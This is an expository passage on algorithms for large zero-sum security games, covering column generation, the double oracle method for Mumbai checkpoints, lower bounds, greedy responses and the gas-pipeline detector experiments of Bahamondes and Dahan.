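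In their hard game, both players pick a corner of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner has a height, and every corner except one, the peak, has a higher neighbour. The attacker gains 1 if its corner is higher than the defender's and 0 otherwise, except when both pick the peak. Then it gains 1/4 if the peak's height is even and 3/4 if it is odd. Both players should pick the peak, so the game value is 1/4 or 3/4, and computing it means finding out whether the peak's height is even or odd.

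A best-response oracle helps little here. Given a mixture that leaves out the peak, the oracle can check the corners in the mixture and their neighbours, and return the highest. That corner is a best response for either player because it is higher than everything in the mixture, but it may be only one step further up the slope. Work by David Aldous and Scott Aaronson shows that any method that learns heights in this local way may have to examine about √N corners.

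Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. It picks about √N strategies at random, which probably include one that does nearly as well as the best, and then keeps track of the few that can still overtake it. Without an oracle, the time is of order N, so the oracle helps a great deal in theory. In practice, the constants are prohibitively large. For 1.7 × 10¹³ strategies on each side, a gap of 1% and a 10% chance of failure, their formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ rounds.

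This is consistent with the faster methods, because the hard game has no sites over which payoffs add up. In an additive security game, the totals for 100 sites determine the record of every defence set, so Hedge can work with 100 multipliers, and 100 random numbers are enough to perturb all 17 trillion sets. On the cube, knowing the payoffs at one corner gives almost no information about distant corners, so a program would need a separate multiplier or random number for each of the N strategies. Hazan and Koren cite Kalai and Vempala's linear problems as a case where extra structure allows much faster learning.

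The lower bound also applies only when both sides have many options. If the attacker has few, it can still learn while the defender best-responds, even if the payoffs have no additive structure. This approach doesn't help when both sides have many options and losses interact.

Hazan and Koren measure total time, including the time to write down each mixture that goes to the oracle. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, count oracle calls instead. Their learner predicts yes-or-no labels and competes with the best rule in some class, which it can access only through an oracle that returns the rule with the fewest errors on any given data. They prove that a learner making Q calls over T rounds, with Q much smaller than √T, can be forced to have regret of order T/Q. With 100 calls in a million rounds, the regret can be of order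 10,000. A defender who knows the feasible family has more information than this learner, so the bound does not apply directly to security games.

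## Linear programs and growing lists of strategies

Learning rules only approximate the game value, and halving Hedge's error bound takes four times as many rounds. Linear programming finds the value exactly and can use the same best-response oracles. In a large game, it can start from a short list of strategies and add another only when it would improve a player's result. The list often stays short, but in some games it grows very large before the method stops.

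### A small program for an attacker with many strikes

The linear program for a fully listed game has one constraint for each attack, or about 75 million constraints with five strikes and 100 sites. If the gain from an attack is the sum of the gains from its separate strikes, a program with 101 constraints is enough.

Let A(S, i) be the attacker's expected gain from striking site i when the defender protects the set S, so that the exposure of site i is the average of A(S, i) over the defender's mixture. As in the earlier program for attack budgets, the sum of the r largest exposures is the minimum of rγ + Σλ(i), where γ is a threshold and λ(i) covers any excess of site i's exposure over it. (These λ(i) are unrelated to the Hedge multipliers.) The defender can therefore solve

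> minimise rγ + Σᵢ λ(i)
>
> subject to γ + λ(i) ≥ Σ p(S) A(S, i) for every site i, summing over the feasible sets S,
>
> Σ p(S) = 1,

with all the unknowns non-negative.

Bahamondes and Dahan prove that this program is equivalent to the full one. It has one constraint per site and one for the probabilities, however many strikes the attacker has. Each site's constraint has a *dual price*, the rate at which the defender's loss would rise if strikes on that site gained slightly more. An optimal attacker strikes each site with probability equal to its dual price.

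In the gas networks that Bahamondes and Dahan study, sensors miss some attacks and their ranges overlap, so the loss depends on which sensors are on duty together. The defender therefore needs a probability for every feasible set of sensors, not just the coverage vector that the earlier program used.

The program therefore has few constraints but one unknown for each feasible set. However, as in the one-strike game, some optimal defence for 100 sites uses at most 101 sets.

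### Column generation

*Column generation* searches for those few sets without listing the rest. In a linear program written as a table, each feasible set has its own column, and the method adds columns one at a time.

It starts by solving a restricted program that contains only a few feasible sets. The solution gives a mixture of those sets, its worst-case loss ν, and, through the dual prices, an attack a(i). A best-response oracle then searches all the feasible sets for the one with the smallest expected loss against this attack. The *reduced cost* of a set S is that expected loss minus ν:

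> Σᵢ a(i) A(S, i) − ν.

If the best set has a negative reduced cost, the method adds it and solves the program again. Otherwise, the attack gains at least ν against every feasible set. The current mixture loses at most ν, so the attack and the mixture are both optimal.

In the three-site game with two strikes, the method can start with "guard site 1" as the only listed defence. The attacker then strikes sites 2 and 3 and gains 5. The best response is to guard site 2, which reduces the loss to 1, so the method adds that defence to the list. The new linear program gives guard probabilities of 5/6 for site 1 and 1/6 for site 2, an expected loss of 13/3, and attack probabilities of 2/3, 1 and 1/3 for sites 1, 2 and 3. Guarding site 3 against this attack would give an expected loss of 8, which is more than 13/3, so the method stops.

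The user can also stop early, since the game value lies between the restricted program's loss and the oracle's answer. In the example, these bounds were 1 and 5 before the second defence was added to the list.

Bahamondes and Dahan prove that the oracle's problem of finding a best response is NP-hard for overlapping, imperfect sensors, even if the attacker has one strike, all the sensors are equally reliable, and at most two sensor positions can watch any one pipe. They solve it as an *integer program*, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

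An attack goes unnoticed only if every sensor in range misses it, so the probability of this is a product, which a linear program cannot contain directly. Bahamondes and Dahan build the product step by step. For each pipe, they go through the possible sensor positions and let u be the chance that an attack has escaped the sensors considered so far. A position with detection probability d has a variable x, equal to 1 if it holds a sensor and 0 otherwise. If the position can watch the pipe, the next value of u must be at least u(1 − d) and at least u − x. When x is 0, the second condition keeps the chance from falling, and when x is 1, it has no effect and the first lets the chance fall to u(1 − d). The solver makes these chances as small as the conditions allow.

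### The double oracle method

Column generation still requires a short description of everything the attacker can do. If the attacker chooses a route through a city, there may be trillions of routes, and no simple list of probabilities describes how they interact with the guards. The *double oracle method*, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003, keeps a short list of strategies for each player.

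In each round, a linear program finds an equilibrium of the small game in which both players use only their listed strategies. One oracle then searches all feasible defences for the best response to the attacker's equilibrium mixture, and another searches all feasible attacks for the best response to the defender's. The method adds any response that gives its player a better result than the small game's value, and stops when neither response does.

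For the three-site game with one strike, start with one guard position and one target, both at site 1:

| Round | Guard positions listed | Targets listed | Value of the small game | Bounds on the full game's value | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 4 | Strike site 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 | 0 to 4 | Guard site 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 to 2.4 | None |

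In round 3, the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.6 and the attacker strikes it with probability 0.4. Striking site 3 would gain the attacker only 1, and guarding it would leave the defender with a loss of 4.8. The method therefore stops at the exact value of 2.4 without adding site 3 to either player's list. In the hand-run Hedge example, the gap was still 0.45 after five rounds because the attacker kept some probability on site 3.

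If site 3 were worth 3, a strike there would gain the attacker more than 2.4, so the method would add it to the attacker's list. The attacker in the next small game would always strike site 3, so the method would add guarding site 3 to the defender's list. It would then stop at a value of 8/3.

The small game's value can be above or below the true value, since both players have fewer options than in the full game. In the table it goes from 0 to 4 and then to 2.4. The user needs the two oracles' answers to get reliable bounds. When the method stops, each player's mixture is a best response to the other's in the full game, so the pair is an equilibrium. The method must eventually stop because every round before then adds at least one new strategy, and there are only finitely many strategies.

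### Checkpoints in Mumbai

After the attacks of November 2008, police in Mumbai began scheduling a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models the problem as a game on a road map. The attacker starts at one of several entry points, such as a landing place on the coast, and picks a route to one of several targets. The defender places k checkpoints on roads. The attacker gains the target's value if the route avoids every checkpoint, and nothing otherwise. Even a network of 20 junctions with a road between every pair has about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints and about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes.

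RANGER, an earlier method for this game, avoids both lists by working with the coverage of each road. It estimates the chance of catching an attacker by adding the coverages along the attacker's route. This overstates the chance if two checkpoints are sometimes on that route on the same day.

Jain and colleagues use a small network to show how large the error can be. Three parallel roads lead from the entry point to target 1, and a single road leads from there to target 2. The targets are worth 1 and 2, and the defender has two checkpoints. RANGER covers each parallel road with probability 3/5 and the last road with probability 1/5, and estimates a loss of 0.4. But whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on a parallel road, so some routes have two checkpoints. An attacker who picks a parallel road at random and continues to target 2 gains 8/15, or about 0.53. Jain and colleagues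 state that the loss in this case is at least 4/5, but their general formula gives 8/15. The best defence blocks the last road a third of the time and limits the loss to 4/9, or about 0.44.

The error grows with the value of target 2. If that target is worth 100, RANGER estimates a loss of about 0.5, but the defender actually loses at least 16.9 with RANGER's coverage, compared with about 0.66 with the best defence. In tests on a map of part of Mumbai with 45 junctions, RANGER's defence was suboptimal in 90% of trials. Its average error was 215, and the average target was worth 500.

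Both oracles in Jain and colleagues' program, RUGGED, solve NP-hard problems. The defender's oracle must find the k roads that block the most valuable combination of listed routes, which includes the *set cover* problem as a special case. To show that the attacker's problem is also NP-hard, Jain and colleagues turn a logical formula into a road network. The attacker must take one road for each clause of the formula, labelled with a condition that makes the clause true, and one for each variable, labelled true or false. The defender picks one label at random each day and blocks every road that carries it. A route can get through half the time only if its labels don't contradict each other, and such a route exists only if the formula can be true.

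RUGGED solves both problems as integer programs, which stay manageable because they refer only to the opponent's listed strategies. For example, the attacker's program has one variable for each road and one for each listed checkpoint plan. A plan's variable must equal 1 if the route passes through any of that plan's checkpoints.

The running times on an ordinary desktop computer of the period were as follows:

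| Junctions on the map | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.9 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 23 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 129 | 6.6 seconds | 33 seconds | 8 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 252 | 17 seconds | 10 minutes | 34 minutes | 9.5 hours |

The largest map had at least 10¹² routes and about 10¹⁰ ways to place four checkpoints, so the payoff matrix was too large even to store. Solving such a game exactly was a considerable achievement, but the time required rises steeply with each extra checkpoint, and Jain and colleagues say that the security forces could deploy tens of them. They conclude that the method needed further work before Mumbai could use it.

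RUGGED spends much of its time on the last improvements. On an artificial network with 50 junctions and two checkpoints, it needed about 310 rounds to reach the exact equilibrium, but after about 210 the gap between its bounds was already within 1% of the largest target value. Better starting lists brought no significant gain and sometimes slowed it down.

### When the lists grow too long

The argument that the double oracle method stops gives only a weak guarantee, because it doesn't rule out the method listing every strategy first. Column generation has the same weakness, since some optimal defence uses few sets, but the method may add many others before it finds those few.

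*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the double oracle method can take this long. Its simplest example amounts to one guard and 2ᵏ equally valuable sites. At equilibrium, the guard must protect every site with equal probability, so an exact solution must list all of them. This is not a serious flaw in the method, since any exact solution that lists strategies would be just as long. The method also finds good approximations quickly, reaching a gap of ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε.

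In a more troubling example, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to N − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers score nothing. The solution is trivial, since both players pick N − 1 at equilibrium. Suppose the highest number in the opponent's mixture is M. Picking M + 1 wins 2 points against M and 1 point against every other number in the mixture, whereas a larger number wins only 1 point against each. The highest number on either list can therefore rise by at most one per round.

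With N = 2²⁰, about a million, there is a one-in-four chance that both randomly chosen starting numbers are in the lower half, in which case the method needs more than half a million rounds. Accepting an approximate answer does not help until the method gets near the top, because before then one player can always gain a lot by picking a slightly higher number. If one player uses Hedge and the other best-responds, about 700 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 10% of the payoff range, though each round updates a million weights.

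Zhang and Sandholm describe this game compactly by letting the players choose the number's binary digits one at a time. A game with about k positions then has 2ᵏ strategies per player. They prove that the number of rounds can grow as 2ᵏ in several classes of games, under different assumptions about how the method starts and breaks ties:

| Class of game | Starting strategies | Tie-breaking | Size of gap that takes exponentially many rounds |
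|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, current position hidden | Random | Irrelevant, as no ties occur | Constant |
| Zero-sum, current position visible | Random | Worst-case choice of best responses | Constant |
| Zero-sum, visible, only one path to each position | Worst case | Worst-case choice of best responses and equilibria | Proportional to 1/k |
| Not zero-sum, hidden, only one path to each position | Worst case | Worst-case choice of equilibria | Proportional to 1/k |

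The second row uses a version of the number game in which the higher number always wins 1 point. Every number above the opponent's highest is then a best response, so the oracle could happen to return the highest number in the game right away. The lower bound assumes that it always returns the next number up instead.

These results do not show that the method is slow for security problems, because the games are not contests over sites or roads. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice the method often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in enormous games. They also consider adding a response only if it improves a player's result by some minimum amount. With this change, the example in the third row no longer shows the method to be slow, but the others still do. It is an open question whether a change of this kind would guarantee a polynomial number of rounds in all zero-sum games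 of that class.

### Strongly polynomial linear programming

If the full payoff matrix is small enough to write down, no growing list is necessary. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, and Narendra Karmarkar introduced a faster family, the *interior point methods*, in 1984. But these algorithms are only *weakly polynomial*. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the input. Writing the three site values to a thousand decimal places could therefore add steps to the calculation, as well as slow each step.

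A *strongly polynomial* algorithm uses a number of operations bounded by a polynomial in the number of input entries alone, and keeps the numbers it produces from becoming too long. On 20 October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still called finding such an algorithm an outstanding open question, which Stephen Smale had put on a list of challenges for the 21st century. OpenAI released one on 24 November, and Kalai (2026) describes it along with other AI results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

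This settles the question for zero-sum games whose payoff matrix is fully listed. With m defences and n attacks, a computer can find the exact game value and optimal mixtures in a number of operations that depends only on m and n. Earlier partial results did not cover this case. Dadush and colleagues describe a 1986 algorithm by Éva Tardos whose running time does not depend on the numbers in the objective or on the right-hand side of the constraints. But Tardos's bound still depends on the coefficients that multiply the unknowns, which in a matrix game include the payoffs.

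The same release disproved the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which concerned the *simplex method*, a widely used way of solving linear programs. The textbook version of this method walks along the edges of a many-sided shape from corner to corner. OpenAI's proof shows that even the shortest such walk can be longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Huiberts expects little practical effect, partly because the smallest shape in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Simplex software also differs from the textbook version. For instance, it slightly perturbs the constraints, which provably makes the method polynomial.

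For large security games, the new algorithm helps only if a short linear program already exists. If the defender can protect any k of 100 sites, the program based on coverage probabilities has about 200 unknowns, and the algorithm applies directly. Even an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of assignments would be too slow on the full list of 1.7 × 10¹³. By Xu's equivalence theorem, solving the game for all payoffs is NP-hard whenever finding the heaviest feasible set is NP-hard.

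The algorithm also does not fix what mainly makes the double oracle method slow. It could solve each round's small game, but in Jain and colleagues' experiments the linear program already took much less time than either oracle. It would not change which strategies the oracles return, so the number game would still need hundreds of thousands of rounds.

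## What happens when best responses can only be approximated

Column generation, the double oracle method and Hedge against a best-responding defender all need a new defence in every round. If finding the best one is NP-hard, the program may have to use an approximation. If every response is within 10% of the best, the final defence is also within 10% of the game value, plus the usual learning error, so the approximation errors do not build up over the rounds. In practice, simple greedy responses often do much better than their guarantees.

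### Why overlapping protection is hard to plan

If no two guard positions protect the same site, the defender can choose the positions that individually prevent the most expected loss. When positions protect some of the same sites, how useful each one is depends on which others are occupied.

Bahamondes and Dahan prove that finding a best response is NP-hard for gas-pipeline detectors by reduction from *vertex cover*, the problem of deciding whether k points in a network can touch every link. In the reduction, each point is a possible detector location, and each link is a pipe that a detector at either end can monitor. The attacker strikes one of the m pipes uniformly at random, and each detector misses an attack within its range with probability 1/(m + 1).

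If k detectors can touch all m pipes, the loss (the probability that an attack escapes) is at most 1/(m + 1). If they leave any pipe unwatched, attacks on that pipe alone add 1/m to the loss. Computing the best response therefore determines whether k detectors can form a vertex cover. With ten pipes, the best response's loss is either at most 0.091 or more than 0.1. These figures differ by only about 10%, so the proof does not rule out a fast algorithm whose responses are slightly worse than the best.

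### How the error reaches the final defence

Suppose the attacker runs Hedge, and the defender answers the attack mixture qₜ with a feasible set Sₜ whose loss is at most α times the smallest possible:

> A(Sₜ, qₜ) ≤ α minᵢ A(i, qₜ), with α ≥ 1.

Let ε be an upper bound on the attacker's average regret and p̄ the average defence. By the definition of regret,

> maxⱼ A(p̄, j) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ A(Sₜ, qₜ) + ε
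>
> ≤ (α/T) Σₜ minᵢ A(i, qₜ) + ε
>
> ≤ αv + ε.

The last step holds because, against any attack mixture, a best-responding defender loses at most the game value v. The first step holds however good the responses are, because Hedge's regret bound applies against any opponent.

If the game value v is 2.4, the responses are within 10% of the best (α = 0.1) and ε is 0.05, the defence concedes at most 2.69. More rounds reduce ε but not α. If the responses are within a fixed amount δ of the best, the same argument shows that the defence concedes at most v + δ + ε.

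An approximate oracle can still help check the result. If its response to some attack has loss ℓ, the best response has loss at least ℓ/α, so the game value is at least ℓ/α. This bound is useful only when α is close to 1.

Column generation has a similar guarantee. Bahamondes and Dahan stop it when the oracle's response improves on the restricted program's current loss ν by at most ε. Because the response is within a factor α of the best, ν is then at most αv + ε. An earlier rule also required the response to be on the list already, and dropping that condition can save many rounds. Column generation may add exponentially many sets before it stops, whereas Hedge has a fixed bound on the number of rounds.

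### Greedy responses under diminishing returns

An extra sensor usually prevents less when more are already in place. A benefit with such *diminishing returns* is called *submodular*. It suits a greedy rule, which starts with no sensors and repeatedly adds the one that increases the total benefit most.

With k sensors to place, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible benefit B. Suppose the sensors placed so far give benefit b. Adding all k sensors of the best set would raise the benefit to at least B. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least B − b, so at least one of them gains (B − b)/k or more. The greedy rule's next sensor gains at least as much, so each step removes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall, B − b. After k steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ B, which is less than B/e.

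*Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (Krause, Roper and Golovin, 2011) combines greedy responses with Hedge in an algorithm called RSense. Its applications include guarding infrastructure and coordinating search-and-rescue helicopters. Hedge keeps a weight for each attack scenario, and the greedy rule chooses sensors against the current mixture of scenarios. An average of benefits with diminishing returns also has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee holds in every round. The proof above, with benefits in place of losses, shows that the average defence secures at least 63% of the best benefit the defender could guarantee, minus ε.

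The method assumes that the attacker has few enough scenarios to list and that benefits lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 scenarios, Hedge's bound guarantees an ε of 0.05 after about 1,380 rounds. But if the attacker can strike any five of 100 sites, Hedge would have to update about 75 million weights each round.

A guarantee about benefits can be weak when restated as one about losses. If the best defence detects 90% of attacks, a defence guaranteed 63% of that benefit may detect only 57%, so the share of undetected attacks could rise from 10% to 43%. The factor α in the earlier proof applies to the loss itself, so it gives a stronger guarantee when the best defence is very good.

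### Other limits on the defender

*Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (Kawase and Sumita, 2018) allows more general rules about which sets are feasible. It also shows that randomising can make the defender's problem easier to solve. Finding the fixed set with the best worst case is NP-hard to approximate, even when benefits are additive and the only limit is the number of sites. The randomised version of that problem can be solved in polynomial time.

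Their learning method corrects a weakness in Krause and colleagues' guarantee, which allows an error that is a fraction of the largest possible benefit. Suppose the defender can guarantee a benefit of 1, the game value, but one scenario offers a possible benefit of 1,000. An error of 1% of the largest benefit is then 10, which exceeds the game value and makes the guarantee worthless. Reducing the error to 1% of the game value takes a million times as many rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the error.

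Kawase and Sumita therefore cap the benefits at some level η. If benefits never fall when the defender adds protection, capping them preserves diminishing returns. A high enough cap also reduces the defender's guarantee only slightly. Let v be the best guaranteed benefit, n the number of scenarios and δ a small fraction, and set η = nv/δ. The defender can play the optimal mixture with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise pick a scenario at random and play the best set for it. In any scenario where the best benefit reaches the cap, the random choice alone contributes an average of (δ/n)η = v. In every other scenario the cap never applies, and the defender still averages at least (1 − δ)v. The range of benefits is now n/δ times v, however large the original benefits were.

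If the benefits are additive, capping the total would make them non-additive, so Kawase and Sumita use a looser cap that keeps them additive. They obtain the following guarantees, each of which holds up to an arbitrarily small error:

| Limit on the defender | Type of benefit | Fraction of the best guaranteed benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Matroid quotas, or a total cost limit | Diminishing returns | 1 − 1/e |
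| μ sets of matroid quotas at once | Diminishing returns | 1/μ |
| μ sets of matroid quotas at once | Additive | 1/(μ − 1) |
| Total cost limit | Additive | 1 |
| None, but extra protection can do harm | Diminishing returns | 1/2 |

For example, a police force might limit how many sites it guards in each district and how many of each type. These two sets of quotas give μ = 2, so the defender can secure about half of the best guaranteed benefit when returns diminish.

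The learning method still needs a list of scenarios, but for additive benefits Kawase and Sumita also give a linear programming method that doesn't. It accepts any set of scenarios described by a manageable number of linear inequalities, even if the set has exponentially many corners. With a total cost limit, it can get as close to the best guaranteed benefit as the user wants. With μ sets of quotas, it guarantees only a fraction 2/(eμ) of that benefit, or about 0.74/μ.

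### More attacks than a computer can list

An attacker who chooses a route through a road network may have exponentially many options, as in the Mumbai checkpoint game. Wilder (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, gives an algorithm, EQUATOR, for such cases. It secures (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%, of the best guaranteed benefit, less a small error.

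The algorithm uses an oracle that finds the attacker's best response to defences that protect each road independently, and does not list the attacks. This is a much weaker requirement than a full best-response oracle. If road i has a checkpoint with probability x(i), the attacker's chance of travelling a route without meeting a checkpoint is the product of 1 − x(i) over its roads. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the attacker can find the safest route to each target by solving a shortest-path problem. With correlated checkpoints, finding the best route is NP-hard.

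Protecting roads independently wastes some resources. On a route with two links, a checkpoint that alternates between them always catches the intruder, but covering each link independently half the time catches the intruder with probability only 3/4. If the route has n links, each covered independently with probability 1/n, the chance of catching the intruder approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows. The fraction lost approaches 1/e, which is the most that independent protection with the same coverage can lose for any benefit with diminishing returns.

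EQUATOR starts with almost no coverage and increases it in K small steps. In each step it does the following:

1. It adds a little random noise to the coverage and asks the oracle for the most damaging attack.
2. It works out how much extra coverage of each road would help against that attack.
3. It repeats this several times, averages the results, and finds the feasible set of roads with the largest total.
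4. It adds 1/K to the coverage of every road in that set.

The noise is necessary because the most damaging attack can change abruptly when the coverage changes slightly. Building up coverage in this way reduces the guarantee by another factor of 1 − 1/e, for much the same reason as the greedy rule does. The final coverage is an average of K feasible sets. The algorithm chooses a day's defence by merging these sets at random until one remains, using a method that keeps the expected benefit at least as high as with independent protection.

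According to Wilder, the algorithm came close to the optimum in experiments and handled much larger networks than earlier methods. A stronger oracle for the attacker improves the guarantee to 1 − 1/e. The running time also depends on the largest benefit any single item can provide.

The scoring in Wilder's network example suits targets of equal value. The defender earns a target's value by intercepting an attack on it, and nothing if the attack succeeds. Suppose two targets worth 1 and 10 lie on separate roads and the defender has one checkpoint. An attacker who minimises this score prefers the target worth 1, so the defender would guard it with probability 10/11. If the attacker instead gains the value of a target it reaches, the defender should guard the target worth 10 with probability 10/11. To avoid this reversal, the defender can define the benefit as a constant minus the loss, with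 the same constant for every attack.

### Detectors that can miss

Bahamondes and Dahan presented their gas-pipeline study at a conference on economics and computation in July 2025 under a new title, *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*. In their model, the defender places a limited number of detectors, and the attacker strikes up to r of the m pipelines. A detector at location z notices an attack on a pipeline in its range with probability d(z), independently of the other detectors. The loss is the expected number of undetected attacks:

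> Σᵢ Π (1 − d(z)),

where the sum runs over the struck pipelines, and the product runs over the detectors that have pipeline i in range.

In each round, the attacker updates one probability for each pipeline by Hedge's rule and then applies the entropy projection. The defender can respond with *forward greedy*, the rule already described, or *reverse greedy*, which starts with a detector at every location and repeatedly removes the one whose removal does the least harm.

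A small example shows how each rule can fail. Pipelines 1 to 4 have attack probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. A perfect detector at location A watches pipelines 1 and 2, one at B watches 3 and 4, and one at C watches 2 and 3.

| Detectors available | Best placement | Forward greedy | Reverse greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, loss 0.4 | C, loss 0.4 | A or B, loss 0.5 |
| 2 | A and B, loss 0 | C and A or B, loss 0.2 | A and B, loss 0 |

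Forward greedy picks C first because it covers the most likely targets, but this is a mistake when a second detector is available. Reverse greedy removes C first because A and B together make it redundant, which is the wrong choice if the defender can keep only one detector.

### Curvature

The guarantee for reverse greedy depends on how much the detectors duplicate one another. A detector may reduce the loss by less when every other location already has one than it would on its own. The *curvature* c is the largest fraction of its effect that a detector at any location loses in this way. If the detectors' ranges do not overlap, c = 0. If detectors at two locations cover the same single pipeline and each detects half the attacks, either one reduces the expected loss from a strike there by 0.5 on its own but by only 0.25 when the other is present, so c = 0.5.

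Reverse greedy's loss is at most 1/(1 − c) times the smallest possible. Bahamondes and Dahan bound this factor by 1/(1 − d)ʰ, where d is the highest detection probability and h is the largest number of locations that can watch the same pipeline. Their proof also works with the exponent h − 1, because at most h − 1 other locations can watch a pipeline that a given location watches. With d = 0.8 and h = 3, this lowers the bound from 125 to 25.

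When the curvature is 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite factor unless P = NP. The proof again uses vertex cover, but with perfect detectors. The smallest loss is zero exactly when the available detectors can touch every pipeline. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an algorithm that guaranteed a finite factor would have to find such a vertex cover whenever one exists.

Forward greedy has a different kind of guarantee. If L is the smallest possible loss, its loss is at most

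> κL + (1 − κ)r, with κ = (1 − e^(−c))/c.

The number κ falls from 1 to about 0.632 as the curvature c rises from 0 to 1. This bound comes from the guarantee for detected attacks and remains finite when c = 1. But if a perfect response exists, forward greedy may fall far short of it, as in the example with two detectors. Bahamondes and Dahan therefore consider forward greedy's guarantee the weaker of the two.

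### How many rounds the learning takes

If every response is within a factor α of the best, the learned defence concedes at most αv + ε after

> T ≥ 4r² max(ln(m/r), 1)/ε²

rounds. This follows from setting the average regret bound for the projected updates, 2r√(ln(m/r)/T), equal to ε. The maximum with 1 covers cases where the attacker can strike more than about a third of the pipelines.

The French network in the study has 964 pipelines and 20 simultaneous attacks. Bahamondes and Dahan set ε to 0.001m, which is 0.964 attacks. Since ln(964/20) ≈ 3.88, the bound is

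> 4 × 20² × 3.88/0.964² ≈ 6,700 rounds.

The number of detectors does not appear in the formula. If r and ε are fixed fractions of the number of pipelines, m, then m has no effect either. In all ten networks of the study, the attacker can strike about 2% of the pipelines and ε is 0.1% of their number, so the bound lies between about 6,300 and 9,800 rounds.

### Results on ten gas networks

Bahamondes and Dahan used maps of gas networks in five European countries and five US states. The detectors were drones with thermal cameras, based at compressor stations and processing plants, and each could patrol pipelines within 50 kilometres. They drew each station's detection probability at random between 0.5 and 1. The defender had just enough detectors to watch 80% of the pipelines (70% in Germany and 57% in France).

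The table compares exact column generation with two approximate methods that use forward greedy. Each error is the amount by which a defence's worst-case loss exceeded the game value.

| Network | Stations | Detectors | Exact column generation | Greedy column generation | Hedge with forward greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 103 | 13 | 1.6 s | 0.3 s, 0.00% | 3.1 s, 1.07% |
| California | 51 | 9 | 2.8 s | 0.7 s, 0.39% | 9.7 s, 1.23% |
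| New York | 47 | 7 | 9.0 s | 3.5 s, 0.32% | 24.3 s, 1.07% |
| Louisiana | 196 | 11 | 209 s | 32.9 s, 0.79% | 58.2 s, 0.85% |
| Poland | 256 | 16 | 466 s | 1.3 s, 0.82% | 12.1 s, 1.27% |
| Oklahoma | 642 | 12 | 2,760 s | 91.3 s, 0.90% | 138 s, 0.72% |
| Texas | 304 | 30 | 4,826 s | 508 s, 0.41% | 148 s, 0.84% |
| Italy | 302 | 21 | 9,601 s | 2.6 s, 1.44% | 18.6 s, 1.26% |
| France | 828 | 25 | 15,645 s | 39.9 s, 1.02% | 48.6 s, 1.05% |
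| Germany | 638 | 23 | 22,569 s | 23.6 s, 0.93% | 40.5 s, 1.16% |

For Germany, the exact method took more than six hours, while Hedge took 40.5 seconds. Hedge's error of 1.16% amounts to about 0.15 undetected attacks. Even the optimal defence misses 12.85 of the 18 attacks on average, so this error matters far less than the shortage of detectors.

Greedy column generation was faster still on every network except Texas. Hedge always needs thousands of rounds to reach this accuracy, and it was slower than even the exact method in Great Britain, California and New York. Hedge did better with many detectors. Bahamondes and Dahan repeated the French test with up to 100 detectors, too many for the exact method. The running times of column generation rose steeply, while Hedge's stayed roughly level. At the largest numbers of detectors, Hedge with forward greedy was up to ten times as fast as the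 other approximate methods. The true errors in these larger tests are unknown because the exact value is not available.

The methods also produce defences that randomise over very different numbers of placements. For France, the exact defence uses 91, greedy column generation uses between 123 and 146, and Hedge uses about 6,000, roughly one for each round. Using more placements makes the inspection schedule more complicated. The defender could reduce the number by solving one linear program restricted to the placements that Hedge found. This program has an optimal solution that uses at most 965 placements and has a worst-case loss no higher than that of the original mixture. Kawase and Sumita suggest a similar final step for their method.

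### Why the weaker guarantee did better

Reverse greedy, which supposedly has the stronger guarantee, did worse in almost every comparison. In Italy its error was 4.91% with column generation and 6.60% with Hedge, compared with 1.44% and 1.26% for forward greedy. It was also slow when combined with Hedge. In Oklahoma, where it has to remove 630 of 642 detectors in every round, it took 1,833 seconds, while forward greedy took 138.

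The example with locations A, B and C suggests one reason. Reverse greedy makes its first decisions when nearly every station has a detector, so it tends to remove stations that are redundant only because of neighbours it will later remove. Forward greedy makes its decisions when few detectors are in place, which is much closer to the defender's real situation. The difference matters a great deal here because the defender has only 25 detectors for 828 stations.

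The guarantees themselves also favour forward greedy on these networks. With 828 random detection probabilities between 0.5 and 1, the highest is typically within 0.001 of 1. The simple bound on reverse greedy's factor then exceeds 1,000 as soon as ranges overlap, which is useless when the attacker has only 20 strikes. The true factor may be smaller, but Bahamondes and Dahan do not report the curvature. For forward greedy, the same averaging argument as before shows that the learned defence concedes at most

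> 0.632v + 0.368r + ε

even at the worst curvature. For France, where v = 15.16 and r = 20, this is about 16.9 undetected attacks plus ε, or 12% above the game value before the learning error.

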